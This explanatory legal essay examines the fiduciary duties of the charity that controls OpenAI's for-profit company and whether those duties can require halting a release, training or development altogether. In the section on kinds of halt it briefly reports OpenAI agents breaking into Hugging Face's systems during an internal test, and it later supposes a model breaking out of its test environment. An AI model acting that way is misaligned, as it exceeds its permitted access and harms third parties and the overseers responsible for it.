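# Legal duties of nonprofit boards that control for-profit AI companies, and whether those duties can require a halt

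## How a charity came to control an AI company

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is a for-profit business controlled by a charity. The charity, the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), is a Delaware nonprofit corporation that was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025. The business, OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), develops and sells AI systems and raises money from investors. The Foundation's directors appoint the company's directors, and they have a legal duty to use that position for the Foundation's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2024) defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

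A few other AI developers also place a body with a public mission above their investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust in a comparable position. OpenAI is the main case because a charity controls it, so charity law, which is old and fairly strict, governs what the charity's directors may do with the company.

### What a charity's directors owe, and to whom

A business corporation has stockholders, who elect the directors and share the profits. A nonprofit corporation has no such owners. It can earn a large surplus, but nobody has a personal claim to that money, which must go to the purposes stated in the corporation's founding document, the certificate of incorporation. Delaware charities have "members" instead of stockholders. The members are often just the directors themselves (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*), in which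 case the board in effect elects itself.

The directors also cannot free the money by closing the charity. Federal tax law requires that whatever remains after debts go to another charity or to a government for public purposes. Aprill and colleagues explain that if the directors instead rewrite the charity's purposes, the assets it already holds stay devoted to charity. Some Delaware case law ties a charity's general assets to that particular charity's purposes.

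The directors' obligations are fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act carefully and loyally for another person or, in a charity, for its purpose. Care means that directors find out what they need to know before deciding. Loyalty means that they put the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests and everyone else's. A director who studied a safety report closely and then voted to release a dangerous product to raise the value of their own shares would have been careful but disloyal.

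Stockholders who think a board has breached its duties to them can sue, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually a large and vaguely defined public, and most of them have no right to bring a case. State attorneys general enforce the board's duties on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The California Attorney General (2025) also supervises the OpenAI Foundation, under a state statute that covers nonprofits from elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California.

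### The structures of 2015, 2019 and 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products or revenue. OpenAI says it raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk, and received computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A halt would have been legally simple in those years because the board ran the laboratory directly and no investor stood to lose anything.

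OpenAI gave up this simple structure after its founders concluded that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which limited partners put in money and a general partner makes the decisions. The Foundation controlled the general partner. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the duty to the OpenAI Charter, the organization's published statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the Foundation's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Aprill and colleagues quote a blunter warning, from the operating agreement of a subsidiary in which Microsoft became a minority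 owner, that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The cap limited investors in the first round to 100 times what they had put in. An investor who contributed $10 million, the sum TechCrunch used to explain the scheme at the time, could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the $500 million above the cap would go to the Foundation. If the share came to $300 million, the investor would keep all of it and the Foundation would get nothing from that stake.

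The hundredfold limit applied only to the first round, though people often describe it as a general rule. Later investors had different caps, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. OpenAI expected the multiples to fall over time. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, so it would have restricted returns less and less.

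By late 2024 OpenAI wanted more capital than it thought investors would supply on these terms. Its December 2024 plan also complained that the structure kept the board from directly considering investors' interests. That restriction had been an advantage for anyone who wanted a halt to be possible, because directors who cannot weigh investors' losses have one less reason to continue. Under the plan, a new for-profit corporation would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

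Review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware led OpenAI to drop that plan. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Two documents from October 2025, together called the restructuring agreements, contain the final terms: a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, and a statement of no objection from the Delaware Attorney General. Each is based on a list of commitments by OpenAI.

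The restructuring turned the capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). This is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people whom the business affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate. As The News International noted of the 2024 plan, a PBC's board has to "balance" the mission against profit, which does not require the board to put the mission first. The restructuring agreements are stricter on safety and security issues, where the company's directors may consider only the mission.

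Ordinary stock replaced the capped shares. The return of the first-round investor in the example above is no longer capped at $1 billion, and the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for a fixed block of shares. People disagree about whether that was a good exchange. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls the restructuring as a whole "a major loss for the public", but concedes that the shares let the Foundation start spending sooner. The old claim would have been worth most if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable, and might have been worth nothing otherwise.

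### Who owns the company and who controls it

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

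The most recent detailed figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. According to the newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $167 billion on December 31, 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The same organization started that year with about $14 million on hand. Its stake has almost certainly gained value since. Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives a much higher valuation for the whole company as of November. However, 26% of $1.25 trillion would not be a reliable estimate of the stake, because new share issues can reduce an existing holder's percentage.

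These percentages show how the company's gains are divided. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake at closing but cannot appoint any of them. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors even if its economic share fell to 15%, as long as it kept the Class N shares. Founders of technology companies often keep voting control with a small part of the equity. This case is unusual because the controlling holder is a charity, whose directors may not use that control for private gain.

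Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, explained that the Foundation's stake grows with the company's success and will fund its philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. A halt that cut the share price by a tenth would have reduced the value of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025 by about $14 billion. Whether directors may treat such a loss as a reason not to halt depends on the charity's purpose, of which grantmaking is at most one part.

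### Three kinds of halt

"Halting" can mean stopping a release, stopping training or internal use, or winding down development altogether. The legal position is different for each.

Stopping a release is the best-documented power. Both restructuring agreements recognize that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice (quoted in Not For Private Gain). Little is public about when or why it made those requests.

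It is less clear whether the Foundation could order a halt to training or internal use. In August 2026 OpenAI itself chose to pause some training and testing as its then unreleased model Astra approached a level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. The clause on halting in the California Attorney General's memorandum covers "the release of models or AI systems" but does not address training as explicitly. Another clause gives the SSC oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment" and an approval right over the company's actions in that area. A lawyer could fairly argue that development includes training, but the argument depends on the wording of a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. The power to halt training matters because a model can do harm before it has any customers. In July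 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Winding down is the most drastic kind of halt, and OpenAI has at times contemplated something close to it. Its Charter contains the stop-and-assist commitment, a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that, to avoid a competitive race, it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. Today the company needs the Foundation's written approval for a liquidation or a sale of material assets. This approval right lets the Foundation block either one but not order it. To bring about a wind-down, the Foundation would probably have to work through the directors it appoints to the company's board, who have duties of their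 own. It would also have to explain how ceasing to develop AI serves a charity founded partly to develop it.

Public argument about OpenAI tends to conflate two questions about each kind of halt: whether the board *may* halt and whether it *must*. The board may halt if the governing documents give the directors the authority and a court would leave their decision alone if investors or staff objected. It must halt if carrying on would breach the directors' fiduciary duties and give someone grounds to sue them. A duty to halt is much harder to establish than the power to do so. A board might be entitled either to hold back a model for six months or to release it on schedule, and as long as both choices are lawful, it has no duty to make either one.

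## What the charity's stated purpose says about stopping

A board deciding whether it may or must halt has to start from the charity's purpose. OpenAI has stated the Foundation's purpose in writing many times since 2015, and the versions differ. Only the certificate of incorporation legally defines it. The mission statements in tax filings describe that purpose, and the OpenAI Charter is policy. Both can help a court interpret the certificate, but neither can override it.

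### The certificate and the tax filings

OpenAI filed its first certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015. A copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. The certificate's "specific purpose" was to pay for AI research and for developing and distributing AI technology. The technology would "benefit the public", and the corporation would try to make it open source "when applicable". Neither AGI nor safety appears in the clause. Two other provisions matter more for a halt. Under them, the corporation does not exist for anyone's private gain, and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the stated purposes.

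OpenAI amended the certificate on April 23, 2020, but kept the bar on private gain. In an open letter opposing OpenAI's first restructuring plan, Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes the new purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation kept the mission in the certificate when the restructuring closed, and the company adopted an identical one.

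The Foundation also has to describe its mission briefly in its yearly federal tax return, and the wording on safety has changed over time. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 through 2024. In the early returns OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2021 its mission became "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself. OpenAI added "safely" in 2022 and kept it in 2023. In 2024 it dropped the word and cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had contained "safely". On Willison's list only two did, although all mentioned safe AI in some form.

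In an article published by The Fletcher School at Tufts University, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, calls the deletion "a significant shift." It may well signal such a shift in OpenAI's priorities, but its legal effect is small. The 2024 return repeats words that had been in the certificate since 2020, and the edit did not change the purpose the directors serve. The return still matters somewhat because, as Willison notes, the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission.

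Critics of a release lost a useful argument when "safely" was removed from the statement. They could previously point to safety as a condition separate from benefit. Now they have to show that an unsafe system fails to benefit humanity, which is easy if the system causes a catastrophe but much harder if it helps hundreds of millions of people and badly injures a few.

How far a court would consider outside evidence depends on how clear it finds the certificate. According to Not for Private Gain, Delaware courts read certificates much as they read contracts. They apply the plain meaning of the words and turn to outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous. California courts admit such evidence more readily, as long as the wording could reasonably have the meaning the evidence is meant to support.

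### To build AGI, or to ensure that it benefits humanity

The Foundation's stated purpose is ambiguous in a way that matters a great deal for a halt. It could be to have OpenAI build AGI in a form that helps people, or it could be to bring about a good outcome for humanity, with OpenAI's development work as one means of doing so.

The case for the "ensure" reading begins with the certificate's main verb. The directors have to ensure an outcome, no matter who builds the AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build AGI directly but would also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said more bluntly in a 2019 interview that Not for Private Gain quotes: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Answering Musk's lawsuit in court in April 2025, OpenAI similarly described its one mission since 2015 as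 ensuring that AGI benefits all humanity.

The best textual argument for the "build" reading is that OpenAI cannot ensure that AGI benefits humanity without taking part in its development. According to the Charter, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The word "benefits" also presupposes that AGI exists, so a charity that prevented AGI forever would hardly be ensuring that it benefits anyone. The history also supports this reading. The 2015 certificate made funding AI development the purpose itself, and the tax returns for 2021 to 2023 used the word "build". In an email of May 2015, Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, reasoned that AI was probably coming anyway and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

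Legally, "ensure" is the better reading. The argument about sidelines shows that building AGI may be a good method, perhaps the best one available when OpenAI published the Charter in 2018, but it does not make building AGI the purpose. However, Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that OpenAI still sometimes describes its mission as building AGI.

The two readings lead to different results for each kind of halt.

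| Kind of halt | If the purpose is to build AGI | If the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | Permissible, since a delay can make the eventual product safer | Permissible, even if the board never expects to release the model |
| Stopping training or internal use | Permissible as a pause, with a plan to resume | Permissible for as long as continuing is the greater danger |
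| Winding down development | Very hard to square with the purpose | Permissible if humanity would be better off without OpenAI's participation, for example because another developer is more careful |

The "ensure" reading allows every kind of halt but does not compel one, because the board must still judge what would happen if OpenAI stopped and its competitors did not. A director who honestly believes that the competitors are more reckless could conclude that carrying on serves humanity better. Not for Private Gain answers that this argument assumes OpenAI is safer than its competitors, and that OpenAI's record does not support the assumption. The letter cites hurried safety testing and a broken promise to give 20% of the company's computing power to its safety team. On competition from China, it suggests that OpenAI could transfer its staff, computing power and intellectual property to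 another American developer. People will disagree about these points, but on the "ensure" reading the directors should examine the evidence for the claim that OpenAI has to stay in the lead each time a serious risk comes up, whereas on the "build" reading they could more or less assume it.

"Ensure" can also mean "to make certain", which would favor caution. A board that approved a model it believed had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster could not easily claim to meet that standard. The counterargument is that no charity can guarantee the future of a technology, so a court would probably read "ensure" as closer to "work towards". The certificate's phrase contains no figure for acceptable risk, and a judge is unlikely to supply one.

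A lawyer defending a release might also make the weak objection that the mission is about AGI and the model is only an ordinary AI system. OpenAI undertook in its Charter to avoid enabling uses of "AI or AGI" that harm humanity, and its agreement with California covers risks to teenagers from both AI and AGI. OpenAI (2025) also told California's attorney general that its founders recognized from the start that AGI would bring "tremendous benefits, along with risks". Any sensible reading of the mission includes dealing with those risks before AGI arrives.

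### The duty to keep to the purpose

The duty of obedience requires a charity's directors to keep to its stated purpose and to the law. The board of a cancer charity would break this duty by spending the money on schools, even if it studied the options closely, took nothing for itself, and sincerely thought schools mattered more. New York courts recognize the duty by name, and in 1999 a judge there relied on it in refusing to let the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital sell its buildings and put the money into outpatient clinics.

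Delaware courts normally speak of two duties, care and loyalty, and have not established obedience as a third. But the duty of loyalty has much the same effect, because a director who knowingly acts against the corporation's purpose acts in bad faith, which Delaware treats as a form of disloyalty.

A free-standing duty of obedience differs from the duty of loyalty when directors make an honest mistake. If the Foundation's directors sincerely believed its purpose was to build AGI, and refused a halt for that reason, they would have breached a duty of obedience, but it is much less clear that they would have been disloyal. The agreement with the California Attorney General narrows this gap. It requires the directors to "act in support and furtherance of the Mission" and lists this separately from loyalty and care. Another paragraph requires the board to make the Foundation carry out its purpose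 in accordance with the certificate. Together, these requirements come close to a duty of obedience, though the agreement doesn't use that term.

The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991. It concerned stock dealings by a family foundation, not the release of a dangerous technology. The court judged the foundation's directors by corporate law, which is more forgiving than trust law. But in passages quoted in the letter Not for Private Gain, the court reasoned that because the foundation had a limited charitable purpose instead of a general business one, the people in control had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals" and to safeguard what it owned. If an action posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, it would conflict with the certificate of incorporation and so be *ultra vires*, meaning outside the corporation's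 legal powers. The letter adds that approval by disinterested directors does not save a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose.

For OpenAI, the two halves of this special duty can conflict. A halt might advance the mission but also reduce the value of the Foundation's shares, by $14 billion in the example of a 10% fall in the share price. The directors may consider that loss only to the extent that it leaves the Foundation less able to pursue its purpose, for instance by shrinking its grants for protection against AI risks. The same applies to investors' losses. Not for Private Gain points out that the nonprofit's board could always consider investors' and employees' interests where doing so helped the mission, but never at the mission's expense.

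"Advance" also requires more than avoiding harm. A board that made excellent grants but ignored its control over the company would neglect the asset best suited to its purpose. It is harder to decide what counts as a "palpable and identifiable" threat. A model that has already broken out of its test environment seems to fit those words. A forecast that a later model might do so is far more open to dispute, and *Oberly* gives little guidance on it.

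### The stop-and-assist commitment

The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment is more specific. OpenAI made it because it feared that the last stages of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The commitment applies when a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" is about to reach AGI before OpenAI does, and almost every part of the commitment leaves something for OpenAI to decide.

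The commitment applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the Charter has no test for either quality. In 2025 Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI regards any other leading AI company as aligned with its mission. If OpenAI regards none of them as aligned, the commitment cannot take effect, however close a competitor gets to building AGI.

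The project must also be "close to building AGI" and on course to get there before OpenAI. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a careful competitor has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI puts its own chance at 40%, the commitment probably applies. If OpenAI puts its own chance at 70%, the competitor has passed the suggested threshold but is not ahead, and OpenAI can carry on. There is no agreed way to measure these odds, and the people estimating OpenAI's chances have a large stake in the answer. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman predicted in a 2026 interview that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI running internally before 2027. A company that expects this will rarely conclude that a competitor will get there first.

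OpenAI would then have to stop competing with one project, which is narrower than a general halt. It could perhaps keep selling its existing products, and its help to the other project might bring AGI about sooner. Still, it is difficult to see how OpenAI could stop competing over AGI without ceasing to train its most advanced models, and full assistance could amount to winding down its own development. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the other project would also have to consent.

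The Charter makes the promise in OpenAI's name ("we commit") and does not say who would make the decision. Since the restructuring, the company's board would probably decide first, because it is the company that has undertaken to use the Charter's principles. The Foundation could put pressure on that board by replacing directors, and any deal that involved selling material assets would need the Foundation's written approval.

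By itself, the Charter is a public statement of policy that OpenAI could change. Its stop-and-assist commitment seemed at risk in May 2025, when OpenAI revised its restructuring plan and Not for Private Gain listed the commitment's fate as "Unknown". The restructuring agreements brought it back, though in cautious wording. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's summary of its own terms is more strongly worded, stating that the company will use those principles to carry out the mission (Delaware News, 2025). According to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The same statement concedes that the commitment does not legally bind the company,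 because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The attorneys general have some leverage, but not much. If OpenAI took the Charter off its website, it would plainly break the California agreement, and the San Francisco Superior Court could hear the dispute. If OpenAI instead left the Charter up but kept competing with a company that arguably met the Charter's conditions for stopping and assisting, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI was no longer using the Charter's principles. The judge would then have to decide whether the competitor was value-aligned, how close it was to AGI and whether it was ahead. OpenAI could also cite the Charter's principle of technical leadership, which supports staying at the front. A court order to stop and assist seems very unlikely.

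The commitment is more useful as evidence of what the mission allows. It is hard to argue that the mission forbids OpenAI to stop competing when OpenAI has described a situation in which it would. The commitment also gives the Foundation's directors a reason to ask whether the conditions for stopping are close to being met, since directors who had never asked would have trouble showing that they had taken care. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found the clause still on OpenAI's website but no public plan for carrying it out.

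OpenAI has begun to use a different set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission and lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Stop-and-assist is not among them. The closest passage says OpenAI expects that it will at times have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) noted that the document puts less emphasis on AGI. In June, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) presented the same five principles as the guide to its work. The passage on "proceeding further" could support a pause even where no competitor is ahead, which the Charter's commitment does not cover. But it states only an expectation and does not specify what would trigger a pause. If OpenAI treated the five principles as a replacement for the Charter,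 it would have a problem under the restructuring agreements, which refer specifically to the Charter.

### Why a board cannot simply rewrite the purpose

The formal procedure for changing a charity's purpose is simple. The board votes for an amendment to the certificate and files it with the state, as OpenAI did in 2020. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the directors were also the members who voted on amendments, so no one outside the board had a vote. A board that faced an unwelcome duty to halt might be tempted to replace "benefits all of humanity" with, for example, "promotes the wide use of AI".

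The new wording would have little effect on what the Foundation already owns, because existing assets stay devoted to charity and, under some Delaware authority, to the particular charity's own purposes. The 2015 certificate supports this view, since it makes the property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Three. A lawyer for the board could reply that this means whatever purposes Article Three contains at the time, but then the directors could revoke the dedication by amending that article, and "irrevocably" would mean almost nothing. The Foundation's existing assets include the Class N shares. If the old purpose still governs those shares, the directors have to use their power over the company for that purpose, whatever the new certificate contains.

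A board can ask a court for permission to redirect charitable assets, usually under a doctrine called *cy pres*. The court may approve a substitute purpose close to the original if the original has become impossible or impracticable. Courts developed the doctrine for trusts and restricted gifts, and how far it applies to a charitable corporation's general funds is less settled. In any case, a purpose does not become impracticable because pursuing it would cost money or displease investors, and a purpose about the effects of AGI becomes more relevant as AGI gets closer.

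The directors' duties to the charity also apply when they vote to amend its purpose. The old purpose would still be in force at the time of the vote, so they would need to explain how the change advanced it. An amendment meant to let a dangerous release go ahead would be hard to justify on those terms. Under *Oberly*, the amendment could count as a threat to the charity's goals. It also would not excuse earlier decisions, because a court would judge those by the purpose in force when the directors made them.

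The California agreement gives the Foundation's mission little direct protection against later changes. The mission was to stay the same "as of the Recapitalization", which fixes it on one date and contains no promise about later years. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but the notice clause does not mention a change in the Foundation's own. However, the agreement requires the two missions to be identical. If the Foundation changed its own, it would have to either change the company's as well, and give notice, or break the agreement. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

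## When a board may order a halt and when it must

The Foundation's purpose allows its directors to order any kind of halt but leaves the choice to their judgment. Delaware law protects an honest, informed decision in nearly every case, whether the directors choose to halt or to continue. They must order a halt only in narrow circumstances, most of which depend much more on what they knew, believed or stood to gain than on how dangerous the AI system was.

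### Care, loyalty and good faith

Delaware courts judge a charity's directors by the rules for business corporations, except that the directors' goal is the charity's purpose rather than stockholders' returns. Walsh (1991), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Oberly v. Kirby*, reasoned that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust also chooses the more flexible rules that govern corporations.

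A court will find a breach of the duty of care only if the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves, which is far worse than an ordinary mistake. A board would risk such a finding if it stopped all training because of one alarming newspaper article, without speaking to the company's safety staff, or if it approved a training run in ten minutes without reading the safety report.

Many Delaware corporations have a clause in their certificate that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006) explains that such a clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. The clause also bars only damages, so a court could still issue an order against a careless board.

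Bad faith counts as disloyalty even if a director has no money at stake. In *Stone* the Supreme Court repeated three examples of bad faith from its earlier Walt Disney decision. Directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue some purpose other than the corporation's best interests, intend to break the law, or intentionally fail to act when they know they have a duty to. For the Foundation, acting in the corporation's best interests means pursuing its mission.

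Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board's decision should stand if the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. Anyone who challenges the decision has to show that one of those conditions was missing. Otherwise, the judge does not consider whether the decision was wise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Walsh applied the same restraint to charities, saying that courts may not second-guess their directors' "facially valid decisions."

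### Why a board may halt at great cost

The closest Delaware precedent concerns a charity that risked its best fundraising asset. In *Gassis v. Corkery* (Glasscock, 2014), the state's Court of Chancery considered a relief fund for Sudan whose directors had removed Bishop Macram Max Gassis from the board. The fund had carried the bishop's name for most of its existence and had raised over $25 million in fifteen years. The directors knew that donations might fall without him and had surveyed donors about it. Gassis argued that any action that risked losing his name and likeness necessarily breached their duty. The judge replied that weighing this loss against the harm of keeping him was "precisely the type of business decision the board is charged with making". Gassis had the burden of overcoming the business judgment rule and failed, even though the judge thought the directors' conduct "far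 from transparent".

A halt at OpenAI would raise the same question on a much larger scale. The Foundation would risk shares worth well over $100 billion to avoid a danger to the people it exists to benefit. Its directors do not have to preserve an asset's value if they honestly believe that the activity behind that value threatens the mission. Investors' losses do not change this, although investors may have contractual rights or claims against the company's own directors. The Supreme Court in *Oberly* also warned against actions that jeopardize a charity's assets, and an opponent of the halt would cite that warning. The judge in *Gassis* quoted it in full and still left the decision to the board.

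Directors may also act on dangers that do not appear in the company's accounts. In one Delaware court opinion, a chief executive ran his company well but resisted the board's oversight and would not compromise with his sisters. The directors concluded in good faith that his conduct threatened the company, and the business judgment rule protected their decisions to suspend and later dismiss him.

*Gassis* is a trial court decision about a fund with $6.4 million in cash, and the judge noted that the fund might not have lost the bishop's name. A long halt at OpenAI, by contrast, would certainly do immediate financial damage. Even so, a court would probably not overturn a halt if the directors had studied the evidence, had nothing to gain and believed they were serving the mission. The halt would lose its protection if, for example, the directors held shares in a competitor or mainly wanted to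 punish an executive.

A careful board needs more evidence for a larger halt. A week's delay to a release needs little explanation, but before winding down development, the directors should be able to show that they compared that step with pausing, tightening safeguards and transferring the work to another developer.

### Directors who believe they are defeating the purpose

The duty to halt is clearest when the directors believe that continuing is worse for the mission than stopping. Holland quotes an earlier judgment that directors can act loyally only in the "good faith belief" that their actions are in the corporation's best interest. Directors who believe the opposite and continue anyway, to protect the share price or avoid a fight with staff, are disloyal.

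A challenger would have to prove that the directors believed continuing would harm the mission more than stopping would, and that they chose to continue anyway. Proving that they saw a risk would not be enough, because a director may think that a training run has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and still honestly believe that going ahead is better for humanity.

If the directors believe that only a halt would prevent the harm, they must legally order one. They may choose a smaller measure, such as restricting a model to a few vetted users, if they believe it would be enough.

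It is difficult to prove what a director believed. A court would read minutes, emails and messages, and it could infer bad faith from a decision that nobody could sensibly explain by the mission. But directors rarely write down that they are betraying their charity. They are more likely to persuade themselves that the mission requires whatever the company already plans to do, and a sincere belief is a defense even when it is convenient. The duty still applies when nobody could prove what a director believed. A director who has come to think that the company should stop must vote that way, even if the rest of the board votes to continue and no court ever hears of it.

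### Directors who ignore warnings

The oversight duty requires directors to set up reporting on central risks and not to knowingly ignore serious warnings. It comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about a health care company, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone*. A challenger must prove either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the challenger must also prove that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware judges have called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

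The plaintiffs in *Stone* lost because the board had set up compliance controls and paid attention to them, even though the controls worked badly. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. But it had a compliance officer, a compliance department and an oversight committee, and the directors received a presentation on compliance every year.

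A stockholder had more success in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, its board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings, but the minutes gave no sign that they had told the board. The lower court had thought it sufficient that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and that managers regularly reported on operations. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the directors themselves had to make a good-faith effort to monitor such a central risk. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) calls such risks "mission critical". Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation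 in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that the decision was unanimous. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed but did not find the directors liable.

The risk of dangerous AI is at least as central to the Foundation as the risk of contaminated ice cream was to Blue Bell. The directors' lawyers would reply that oversight claims usually concern lawbreaking, and that training a dangerous but legal model is a business risk. They could cite a case in which a judge dismissed an oversight claim against Citigroup's directors after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages. The Delaware Supreme Court listed that case in *Marchand*. This reply is weaker for a charity, because Citigroup's stockholders had invested in a business that took financial risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the people the Foundation is supposed to benefit. Delaware courts have not settled the point.

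The Foundation has the SSC, so a claim that it had no reporting system would probably fail. A more plausible claim would be that reports of serious danger reached the committee and the directors knowingly did nothing. Even then, the law would usually require only some response, such as ordering an investigation, requiring new safeguards or slowing the work down. The court in *Marchand* said it was examining only whether Blue Bell's board had tried to put controls in place, not how effective they were. It also cited a case against General Motors in which the judge dismissed the oversight claim even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths.

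A halt would be the only adequate response if the directors knew of a grave danger and knew that no smaller measure would reduce it enough. Doing nothing would then be bad faith, because the directors would be ignoring a known duty to act. A temporary halt may also be sensible when reporting to the board breaks down. Directors who learn that staff have been hiding test results have no sound basis for approving the next training run until they have reliable reports again.

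### Directors who knowingly break the law

A director cannot be loyal to a corporation while knowingly causing it to seek profit by illegal means. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this principle in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011), writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," a line quoted in a footnote in *City of Birmingham Retirement & Relief System v. Good*. Stockholders had accused Massey's directors of failing to oversee mine safety. In April 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 workers.

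Directors who knowingly approve a criminal training run act in bad faith, even if they sincerely believe that the run would serve the mission by saving lives.

A challenger has to prove that the conduct was illegal and that the directors knew it was illegal and caused it or let it continue. Morris James' *Kandell v. NIV* (2017) calls the standard "a very high bar". The court allowed the claim in *Kandell* to proceed because the law was clear and the board knew the company's practice well. Directors who relied on a lawyer's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute would probably be safe.

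Directors must stop illegal conduct, and how much they must halt depends on the statute. If a statute prohibited releasing a model before a government test, the directors would have to hold back the release but could continue training. If it prohibited training a certain type of model, they would have to stop the training run. A company that had only failed to file a safety report could file it and carry on. If no statute forbids a dangerous training run, this duty does not require the directors to stop it.

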